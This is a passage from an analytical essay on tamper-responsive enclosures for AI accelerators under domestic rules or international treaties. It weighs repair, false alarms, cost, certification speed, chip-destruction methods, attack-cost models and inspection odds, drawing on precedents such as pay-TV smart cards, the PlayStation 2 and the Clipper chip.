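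Suppose each accelerator has a probability *p* of a fault in the next year that only a technician can fix, and that faults are independent. The chance that none of *n* accelerators in a box has such a fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that someone needs to open the box is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table applies this to four sizes of enclosure. The values of *p* are illustrative, not measured failure rates.

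| Accelerators in the box | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 (a GB300 tray) | 4% | 19% | 34% |
| 8 (a DGX B300 server) | 8% | 34% | 57% |
| 72 (a rack) | 52% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

Even at a 1% failure rate, a sealed rack has about an even chance of needing attention within a year. The real chance would be higher because other parts fail too. A GB300 tray has eight fans and up to eight storage drives, and a technician has to reach inside to replace one of the drives. Accelerator makers could move drives and power supplies outside the sealed part, as HSM makers did with batteries, but they can't move the accelerator or its memory.

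An operator could discard a sealed box when something inside it fails. With one accelerator per box and a *p* of 5%, it would lose 5% of its accelerators a year, which it would have had to repair or replace anyway. With four per box, it would lose about 19%, most of them still working. Sealing a whole rack and discarding it at the first fault would waste far more.

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the system can keep running after a few failures. This suits an NVL72 rack, where every accelerator connects through central switches. Spares are harder to use with Google's TPUs, which pass data from neighbour to neighbour in a grid, so a failed TPU blocks the data that would pass through it.

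At a *p* of 5%, a rack of 72 has a 99% chance of losing no more than eight accelerators in a year. Because failures accumulate, the average rack would have lost about 13 after four years, and an operator who wanted 99% confidence would have to allow for about 21. Averaged over the four years, the rack would have about 10% less computing power than one that technicians repaired immediately.

The remaining option is to open the box under supervision. Götte and Scheuermann devised a procedure for doing this with their spinning enclosure. The operator gives a trusted technician a cryptographic token for shutting down one particular device during a set period. Afterwards, the operator uses the device's secret identity to check that the repair went as planned. The operator can also require several independent witnesses to guard against a dishonest technician. Somebody could still add a malicious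 component while the defences are off.

Supervision would be a lot of work at a large site. With 40,000 accelerators and a *p* of 5%, about 2,000 would fail each year. If the operator had sealed the accelerators in trays of four, witnesses would have to attend the opening of about five trays a day. For a bank this would be an internal matter, but under a treaty the witnesses might have to include inspectors from a rival state.

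Repair therefore favours small enclosures, while encryption and speed of design favour large ones. A tray might be a reasonable compromise if technicians could swap it whole and send it to a trusted workshop. The operator would then need enough spare trays to cover the time in transit, probably more than Lenovo's 2%.

### What would false alarms cost?

IBM warns that the 4770's sensors can permanently disable it if its surroundings leave the permitted range. During operation, the surrounding air must be between 5°C and 40°C and flow over the module at at least 300 feet per minute. Banks can tolerate losing a card because, as Götte and Scheuermann note, HSM users traditionally keep their secrets in several modules at different sites.

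O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer might use for training. If 100,000 accelerator enclosures each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, there would be about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week.

If the alarm only erases a key, someone trustworthy has to inspect each enclosure and load a new key. Two visits a week would be tolerable. If the alarm destroys the chip, the operator loses 100 accelerators a year. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, the yearly loss would be $4 million, or 0.1% of the whole collection's $4 billion value. Ordinary faults would affect 5,000 accelerators a year at a *p* of 5%.

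If the false-alarm rate per box stayed the same, putting 72 accelerators in each box wouldn't change the average loss. There would be only one or two false alarms a year, but each would destroy a whole rack. A larger box would probably have more sensors and therefore more false alarms.

An operator could therefore afford independent false alarms at this rate, even if they destroy chips. The bigger risk is that many enclosures trigger at once. A failed pump could overheat a whole hall of accelerators within minutes, and a software error could make every enclosure of one model misread its sensors. Cold during transport or storage is another shared risk. The 4770 tolerates −34°C in its shipping packaging but must stay above freezing in storage. One cold night in an unheated warehouse could destroy an entire delivery. An adversary could also trigger many enclosures at once to disable a rival's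 data centre.

A 0.1% rate would also be hard to prove. If a test produces no false alarms, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three divided by the total running time of the enclosures tested. To establish a rate of 0.1% a year, a maker would have to run 3,000 enclosures for a year, or the equivalent, without a false alarm. The ten-day server test of the radio-based design could rule out only rates above about 110 false alarms a year.

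Because of this, designers might want a graduated response like the IBM 4758's, with a pause before erasure. But an attacker could try to exploit the pause, and an enclosure can't wait long if it has to disable a chip before someone reaches the guarantee processor.

### What part of an HSM's cost would remain at scale?

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept extra costs of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% if there were high-level support. For a $40,000 accelerator, that is $400–$800, $2,000 and $8,000 respectively.

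Some of an HSM's price comes from low sales volume. Designing an enclosure, testing it and getting it certified cost about the same for 1,000 units as for a million. If this work cost $50 million, it would add $2,500 to the cost of each of 20,000 HSMs, but only $50 to each of a million accelerators. Higher volume should also make materials easier to get. W. L. Gore's mesh envelopes are no longer sold, but an order for a million would give a company a good reason to make a replacement.

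Other costs would recur with every unit:

- **Mesh.** A GB300 tray has about 24 times the surface area of an HSM card's outline, or six times as much for each of its four accelerators.
- **Assembly and key loading.** Workers or machines have to close each enclosure without damaging the mesh, test it, arm it and load its keys in a secure factory.
- **Cooling.** A heat exchanger, an inner pump and colder water from the site all cost money, and these are expenses that an HSM maker doesn't have.
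- **Lost repairs.** Sealing a rack for four years would cost about 10% of its computing power in the example above.

The sensors could be cheap, since researchers have built monitoring circuits from parts costing less than €10. But losing the ability to repair enclosed hardware could alone cost more than the 5% that Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept under regulation. An enclosure that technicians can swap or safely reopen would therefore probably save more money than a cheaper mesh.

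Battery life is one point in accelerators' favour. According to IBM's manual, the 4769, the model before the 4770, uses two coin cells. A coin cell can power a simple mesh monitor for about six years, so an accelerator might leave frontier use before its battery ran down. The accelerator's shorter life also gives the mesh less time to age.

Payment terminals are the best evidence that tamper response can be cheap, since even small shops could afford ones with lid switches, potting and meshes.

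The evidence from payment terminals is for a much lower level of protection, as the paperclip attack showed. Even meeting Visa's threshold of $25,000 per attack would not be enough for an accelerator, because an attack could still cost less than the $40,000 device it unlocked. Terminals are also small and don't need to shed a kilowatt of heat. They show that switches, potting and a modest mesh can be made cheaply in large numbers, but not that Level 4 protection can.

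### Can enclosures keep up with new chips?

IBM published the 4770's data sheet in April 2022 and still listed the card as its latest in March 2026. An HSM maker can therefore spend a year or more on certification and still sell the certified product for several years. NVIDIA, by contrast, plans to release Rubin in the second half of 2026 and Rubin Ultra a year later.

The government review of one recent standalone module, ENFORCER R2, took at least 14 months. Delaying sales of a finished accelerator that long would equal 30% to 43% of the 2.7 to 3.9 years in Epoch AI's estimate. Few makers would agree to that unless their competitors had to wait too. They could start certification before mass production, but the certificate would then have to cover the version they sold.

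Reusing an enclosure across generations would help, and Petrie and Aarne suggest matching the standard dimensions of server trays and racks, such as NVIDIA's open MGX design. Rubin's NVL72 rack still uses a version of MGX, so the outer shape of an enclosure might carry over from the GB300. The cooling and data connections would need to change, since each Rubin gives off at least 50% more heat than a B200. The planned Rubin Ultra racks would hold four times as many accelerators, so even the shape might last for only a couple of generations.

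Protection built into the accelerator itself would take longest to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to lose their place in frontier AI gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started when Petrie and Aarne's report came out in April 2025, the change would have taken until between the end of 2028 and early 2033. It will take longer if growth in computing power slows, because older accelerators will stay useful for longer.

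Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. They therefore favour adding enclosures to finished accelerators, which avoids the wait for a new chip design. However, someone could divert or alter the hardware after it leaves the chip factory and before it is enclosed.

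## Would an enclosure hold against a state that owns the chips?

The owner of an HSM, such as a bank, wants the enclosure to keep out thieves and dishonest engineers, and keeps the module in a guarded computer room. A state that owns accelerators under a treaty may want to defeat the enclosures itself. It controls the building, the guards and the cameras, has as much time as it likes, and can afford to ruin hundreds of chips while its engineers learn to open one.

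A state with those advantages could probably open at least a few accelerators, however good the enclosure. How much that matters depends on how many it needs, what each one costs and whether anyone would notice.

### When the owner is the attacker

Chip security research has mostly tried to protect users' secrets from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues point out that with rules on AI chips, the users themselves could be the attackers. Petrie and Aarne describe four settings in which someone might attack a flexHEG.

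| Purpose of the enclosure | Likely attacker | Does the attacker mind getting caught? | Expected scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | An AI company | Yes | A small number of trusted employees |
| Verifying a treaty | A state | Yes | Perhaps hundreds of specialists |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state that may openly break it | Not once it has broken it | Perhaps thousands of technical experts |
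| Protecting a developer's models | Outside thieves or a rogue employee | Usually | One device may be enough |

Companies have to keep the number of people involved small because any of them could become a whistleblower. Even so, Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped modify its cars to cheat on emissions tests. States have more practice than companies at keeping large projects secret.

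A state might also have helped design the enclosure, since treaty partners are unlikely to trust a design they had no part in. Petrie and Aarne worry that the state could use this role to introduce a subtle weakness known only to its own engineers.

O'Gara and colleagues report that the tools, such as electron microscopes and focused ion beam machines, are getting cheaper, and that chipmakers need much the same equipment to find faults in their own products. A state with a chip industry therefore already has the machines and people who use them every day. The growing complexity of chips makes it harder for an attacker to find a particular circuit and for an inspector to find a malicious change.

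### What happened when customers were the enemy?

Pay-television companies had to protect cards that many of their customers wanted to break. According to *Tamper Resistance*, smart card makers relied on small size and secrecy until about 1995, because buyers would not pay for serious security. In 1993 broadcasters encrypted *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been picking up from British satellites for years. In some countries, including Germany, nobody could buy it legally, so many computer science and engineering students started looking for flaws in the cards.

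The first attacks worked without opening the card. Some pay-TV companies gave every customer a card that unlocked all the channels, then broadcast messages to cancel the ones the customer hadn't paid for. Customers could block those messages with a device between the card and the decoder. Tape over one contact stopped some prepaid phone cards from counting down their credit.

FlexHEGs would avoid the first of these mistakes. An accelerator stops working unless it receives regular updates, so blocking messages wouldn't help its owner. The phone cards are a more worrying precedent. They needed power from the payphone to record each use, and the tape cut off that power. A flexHEG that counts operations would also run on electricity that its owner controls.

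Pay-television companies then put several keys on each card and switched to a new one whenever pirate cards appeared. This worked until pirates learned to read a card's whole memory, including the keys it had not yet used. The companies next added special encryption circuits. The first version was a separate chip inside the card, and hackers tapped the wire between it and the main processor. When the companies moved the circuits into the processor, pirates paid commercial laboratories to reconstruct them.

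Anderson twice changed his view of how well smart cards resist attack. In 2001 he knew of no technology that could make one resist a skilled and determined attacker. By the second edition of his textbook, in 2007, he thought an attack could take a year, cost more than a million dollars and still fail. By 2019 he thought attackers were catching up, and he expected the cost of cloning a card to fall to tens of thousands of dollars, and perhaps to thousands.

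The companies' spending had therefore protected them only for a while. They could also replace a broken card cheaply and take pirates to court, two remedies that a treaty would lack. Anderson credits much of the improvement to legal action. Replacing 100,000 accelerators would be expensive, and a state that breaks into its own chips commits no crime under its own law unless it chooses to outlaw doing so.

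Game consoles create a similar conflict. Anderson explains in *Copyright and DRM* (2020), another chapter of his textbook, that makers sell the console cheaply and recover the money from games. They therefore want to control what runs on it, while owners and rival suppliers often want to remove that control.

For the PlayStation 2, released in 2000, Sony built authentication circuits into the graphics chip and put matching chips in approved accessories. Rival accessory makers needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up. Anderson says such circuits are easier to hide among the many transistors of a large chip than in a small one. This is another reason to build the guarantee processor into the accelerator.

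The PlayStation 2 is the most encouraging of these precedents, because several years is about as long as an accelerator remains useful for frontier AI. But the accessory makers were businesses that had to profit from the attack, which a state would not have to do.

A government that holds a device can buy an attack as well as develop one, and it may not need to defeat the device's best-protected part. In March 2016 the director of the FBI said the bureau could not unlock a dead gunman's iPhone without Apple's help. The FBI got in by paying an outside company, and by August the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov had a working attack that didn't require reading the secret key inside the phone's processor.

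The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993, is the closest precedent for a chip that enforces a government's rule on a reluctant owner. It encrypted messages but attached a field from which the FBI could recover the key. Officials claimed that its tamper protection could withstand a "very sophisticated, well funded adversary". The protection didn't fail, but the check on the field was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. Matt Blaze showed that users could keep trying fields until they found one that passed the check but didn't let the FBI recover the key.

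*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the Clipper chip as a warning against government back doors. Clipper is also a warning that owners will look for any way to pass a compliance check without obeying the rule behind it.

### What has to be lost when someone opens the enclosure?

Unlike an HSM, an accelerator keeps most of its value after erasing its keys, because it can still compute as fast as before. What the enclosure should destroy therefore depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent.

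| What the intruder loses | What the owner can no longer do | What the owner still has |
|---|---|---|
| The attestation key | Prove that the chip is following the rules | A working accelerator |
| The key to firmware that the chip needs | Run the chip without another copy of the firmware | An undamaged accelerator |
| The chip | Use its computing power | Spare parts at most |

For verification, it can be enough that an accelerator loses its attestation key when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every accelerator could regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that inspectors could investigate any that stopped. An owner who had opened an accelerator would then have to explain why it was no longer sending the signal.

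But accelerators also go silent when they break down. If 5% of 100,000 accelerators developed a serious fault each year, inspectors would have about 14 silent ones a day to account for. Unless they could examine each one, some opened accelerators might pass as broken or lost.

The second option is to encrypt something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware or the settings its maker tuned for it. Tampering destroys the key, so the chip won't start. This option suits an enclosure that works as a physical unclonable function (PUF), which loses its key when damaged, and it needs no explosives or high voltages.

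But Petrie and Aarne see a serious flaw in this option. An attacker who gets the firmware once can unlock every chip of that model, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. A state's intelligence service is well placed to recruit such an employee. Encrypting the firmware differently for each chip would not solve this, because the attacker could use one decrypted copy on all of them.

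Enforcement against a hostile state therefore probably requires the third option, which is to destroy the chip.

### Could the enclosure safely destroy the chip?

Petrie and Aarne propose three ways to do this. The easiest to add to an existing accelerator is a set of large capacitors that charge during normal operation. When the alarm goes off, the capacitors discharge into critical parts of the chip and damage its circuits. This method requires no change to the main chip.

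A capacitor holds too little energy to destroy an accelerator with heat, since the accelerator already turns more than 1,000 joules into heat every second. It would instead have to deliver a higher voltage than the chip's transistors can bear. The board's own capacitors, which smooth the power supply, could absorb part of the surge. The surge might also burn out the input circuits and spare the rest, so makers would need to check what a skilled repair team could recover. The charge leaks away once someone unplugs the accelerator, so a battery would have to maintain it. Anyone who repaired or recycled the accelerator would also need a safe way to discharge the capacitor.

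Antifuses are more precise. An antifuse permanently makes a connection when it receives a high voltage, whereas an ordinary fuse breaks one. Designers could spread thousands or millions of antifuses across a chip and make the chip work only if they were set in the right pattern. A tamper alarm would change so many of them that the chip could never run again.

The large number matters because analysts can already repair or bridge a single fuse with laboratory tools, but repairing thousands on every chip would be much more work. Antifuses also seem the safest method for people nearby, since all the damage happens inside the chip. But designers have to include them from the start, so they can't protect existing accelerators.

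The third method is to coat the chip with nanothermite, a material that reacts rapidly and gives off intense heat when a small electrical pulse ignites it. Petrie and Aarne call this more experimental. Militaries have long used thermite in their equipment, including a wartime American cipher machine, but Anderson says that even in military equipment it is difficult to combine tamper resistance with shipping safety, temperature tolerance and reasonable cost.

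In a data centre, thousands of small incendiary charges would sit in crowded racks, close to technicians and hot electronics. Airlines and insurers would presumably object. The coating would also cover the surface through which the chip sheds more than a kilowatt of heat, so it would need to conduct heat well without igniting.

All three methods fail if the attacker can disable the trigger first. Petrie and Aarne suggest using many sensors, each able to set off the response on its own, so that there is no single point to attack. But every extra sensor is another possible source of false alarms.

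A self-destruct mechanism could also be used as a weapon. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might hide a back door in the flexHEG and use it to sabotage a rival's accelerators, either openly with a signal or timer, or covertly by causing errors that are hard to trace. They compare the covert method to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. A state that agreed to enforcement would have to install a device that could destroy its own data centres, and trust that nobody else controlled the trigger. Many states might accept a tamper-evident seal much more readily.

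### How much would each opened chip cost?

PCI's ratings for payment terminals separate the effort of developing an attack from the effort of repeating it, and a simple model can do the same for the cost of opening accelerators. Let

- *F* be the cost of developing the attack
- *N* be the number of usable chips the attacker obtains
- *m* be the cost of each attempt
- *s* be the proportion of attempts that succeed
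- *V* be the value of a chip, which a failed attempt destroys.

The attacker needs an average of 1/*s* attempts for each usable chip, and a fraction 1 − *s* of those attempts destroy a chip. The average cost per usable chip, on top of the price of that chip, is therefore

*F*/*N* + (*m* + (1 − *s*)*V*)/*s*.

Suppose that developing an attack on the enclosure costs $50 million, each attempt costs $5,000, 80% of attempts succeed, and each failure destroys a chip worth $40,000. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones. Excluding development, each successful attack costs an average of (5,000 + 0.2 × 40,000)/0.8, or $16,250. Development adds $5 million per chip if the attacker wants ten chips, but only $5,000 per chip if the attacker wants 10,000, which brings the total to $21,250 per chip.

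The table compares this with a better enclosure that defeats 80% of attempts. The last column assumes the better enclosure only erases its keys, so a failed attempt leaves a chip still worth $40,000 to its owner.

| Usable chips | 80% succeed, failure destroys the chip | 20% succeed, failure destroys the chip | 20% succeed, failure erases keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5.02 million | $5.19 million | $5.03 million |
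| 1,000 | $66,250 | $235,000 | $75,000 |
| 10,000 | $21,250 | $190,000 | $30,000 |
| 100,000 | $16,750 | $185,500 | $25,500 |

An enclosure protects a small number of chips mainly by making the attack hard to develop. For a large number, making the attack unreliable matters much more. For 10,000 chips, raising the development cost from $50 million to $500 million would raise the cost per successful attack from $21,250 to $66,250. If development still cost $50 million but the success rate fell from 80% to 20%, the cost would rise to $190,000, of which $160,000 would be the value of destroyed chips. An enclosure that only erases keys would lose nearly all of the deterrent that comes from destroying chips.

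Designers could lower the success rate by making each enclosure slightly different, as W. L. Gore did with the tracks in its mesh envelopes.

The model probably favours the defender in one respect, because it keeps the success rate and the cost per attempt constant. A team that has opened 1,000 accelerators should be better at opening them than one that has opened ten. A chip could also be worth far more or less than $40,000. If export controls prevent a state from buying replacements, each destroyed chip is a bigger loss, but each usable one is also worth more to it.

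A class break through software would make the enclosure almost irrelevant. If an attack costs almost nothing to repeat and nearly always works, the cost per chip is about *F*/*N*. A $50 million attack would then cost $5,000 per chip across 10,000 chips, or $50 per chip across a million. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state that found a flaw in the guarantee logic could exploit it across all its accelerators, and a leaked copy of the firmware would have a similar effect.

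Some attackers need only one device. With *N* = 1, the estimated cost is about $50 million, which a state might well pay for a rival's most advanced AI model. Opening even ten accelerators would be far less useful to a state that wanted to train its own model in secret. The same enclosure could therefore be good enough to enforce a limit on training but not to protect a model.

### How much damage could one stolen attestation key do?

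If every accelerator has its own attestation key, someone who steals a key can forge reports from only that accelerator. Verifiers could limit the damage by rejecting reports of more work than one accelerator could do, and by revoking the key once they learned of the theft. If a manufacturer gave the same key to every accelerator of one model, a single theft would let the attacker forge reports from all of them. Pay-television companies took this risk when they put a universal key on their cards.

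Even with separate keys, the damage from one compromised accelerator can spread through the network. AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators, so in the protocol that Petrie and Aarne propose, each sender encrypts its data with one temporary key and shares that key with every approved receiver. An attacker who compromised one receiver could read messages from all its senders or forge messages that appeared to come from them.

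Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders could occasionally sign a summary of their recent messages with their private key. Receivers don't have that key, so they couldn't forge the signature. The signed summaries would expose forged messages but wouldn't stop a compromised receiver from reading real ones.

Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from the kind of servers that run AI. Many of these servers offer confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a customer's data in memory and signs a statement about which software it has loaded. Petrie and Aarne suggest using this feature for verification while more secure hardware is being developed, because a developer could give auditors a signed record of how it trained a model.

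In October 2025 several academic teams published physical attacks on confidential computing. For one of them, TEE.fail, researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel processors. They also showed that stolen keys could undermine the assurances of NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies partly on the server's main processor.

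Intel and AMD said their products were not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. In early 2025, NVIDIA did not claim that its products could resist sophisticated physical tampering either. CNAS says the same of commercial chip security in general, and concludes that manufacturers would have to strengthen it considerably to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware.

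The vendors' position is reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly needs protection from other customers and from malicious software. For a treaty, it excludes the most important attacker, the state that owns the chips. The 2025 attacks show what can happen to a good processor when its owner can reach the wiring around it. They don't show that an HSM-style enclosure would fail, since these servers had none. An accelerator's own memory is harder to reach because it sits in the same package as the chip, but the server's main memory would also need protection if the guarantees depended on it.

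### Could a state open thousands of chips without anyone noticing?

If Petrie and Aarne are right that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures at an unknown cost per device, a state could probably afford *F*, but nobody outside classified research knows *m* or *s*. Published attacks on HSMs don't help much, because researchers have had no reason to open thousands of them.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third volume of the flexHEG report, gives several reasons for optimism. It relies on an international body that would oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would look for violations and report them to this body, much as they do with nuclear weapons. A state that wanted to evade limits on AI development would have to compromise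 many chips, which would give these organisations more to find.

Random inspection illustrates the advantage of large numbers. If a state has opened a fraction *f* of its accelerators and inspectors recognise an opened one with probability *d*, the chance that they find none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. The table shows the chance of finding at least one opened accelerator in a sample of 300 from 100,000.

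| Accelerators opened | Inspectors always recognise tampering | Inspectors recognise it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of detecting that a state had opened 10,000 accelerators, even if they missed most of the signs, but they would almost certainly miss it if the state had opened only ten. Failed attempts would also leave evidence. If 20% of attempts succeeded, a state that wanted 10,000 usable chips would destroy another 40,000 and have to account for them.

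This assumes that inspectors choose from all the accelerators and that the state can't move them. CNAS describes a reported smuggling case in which a buyer set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. An inspection of the enclosures would have found nothing wrong. Inspectors would need to return, check each chip's identity and find out what happened to any missing chips.

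The historical evidence on secrecy is also less reassuring than Petrie and Aarne suggest. They say the Biological Weapons Convention, though imperfect, made secret violations harder through impromptu inspections. But the convention has no routine inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining. Other governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A programme to open accelerators could be far smaller. If each attempt occupied one workstation for a day, 50 workstations could make 12,500 attempts in a year of 250 working days.

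Layered protection would make each attempt harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, one made by each rival bloc, so that a back door in one would not open both. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's accelerators, which would give it a strong incentive to make them secure. They don't recommend this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that made it could hide a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

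If two nested enclosures each resist 20% of attempts and fail independently, 64% of attempts would get through both. If development and each attempt also cost the attacker twice as much, the attacker's cost per chip for 10,000 chips would rise from $21,250 to about $48,000. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which this redundancy might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost. That may be too low, because heat would also have to escape through both enclosures.

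Inspection and intelligence are much less useful if a state openly leaves the agreement. It can expel the inspectors and work on its accelerators without hiding anything. If it has already developed the attack on a few chips, which inspectors would probably have missed, it can begin opening the rest immediately.

Other states would at least know that the agreement had ended. If the accelerators needed an update every three months, any that the state hadn't opened would soon stop working. The enclosure would then determine how quickly the state could get its computing power back. With 50 workstations, the state would need a year to produce 10,000 usable chips at a success rate of 80%, or four years at 20%. With 1,000 workstations, it would need two and a half weeks at 80%, or ten weeks at 20%.
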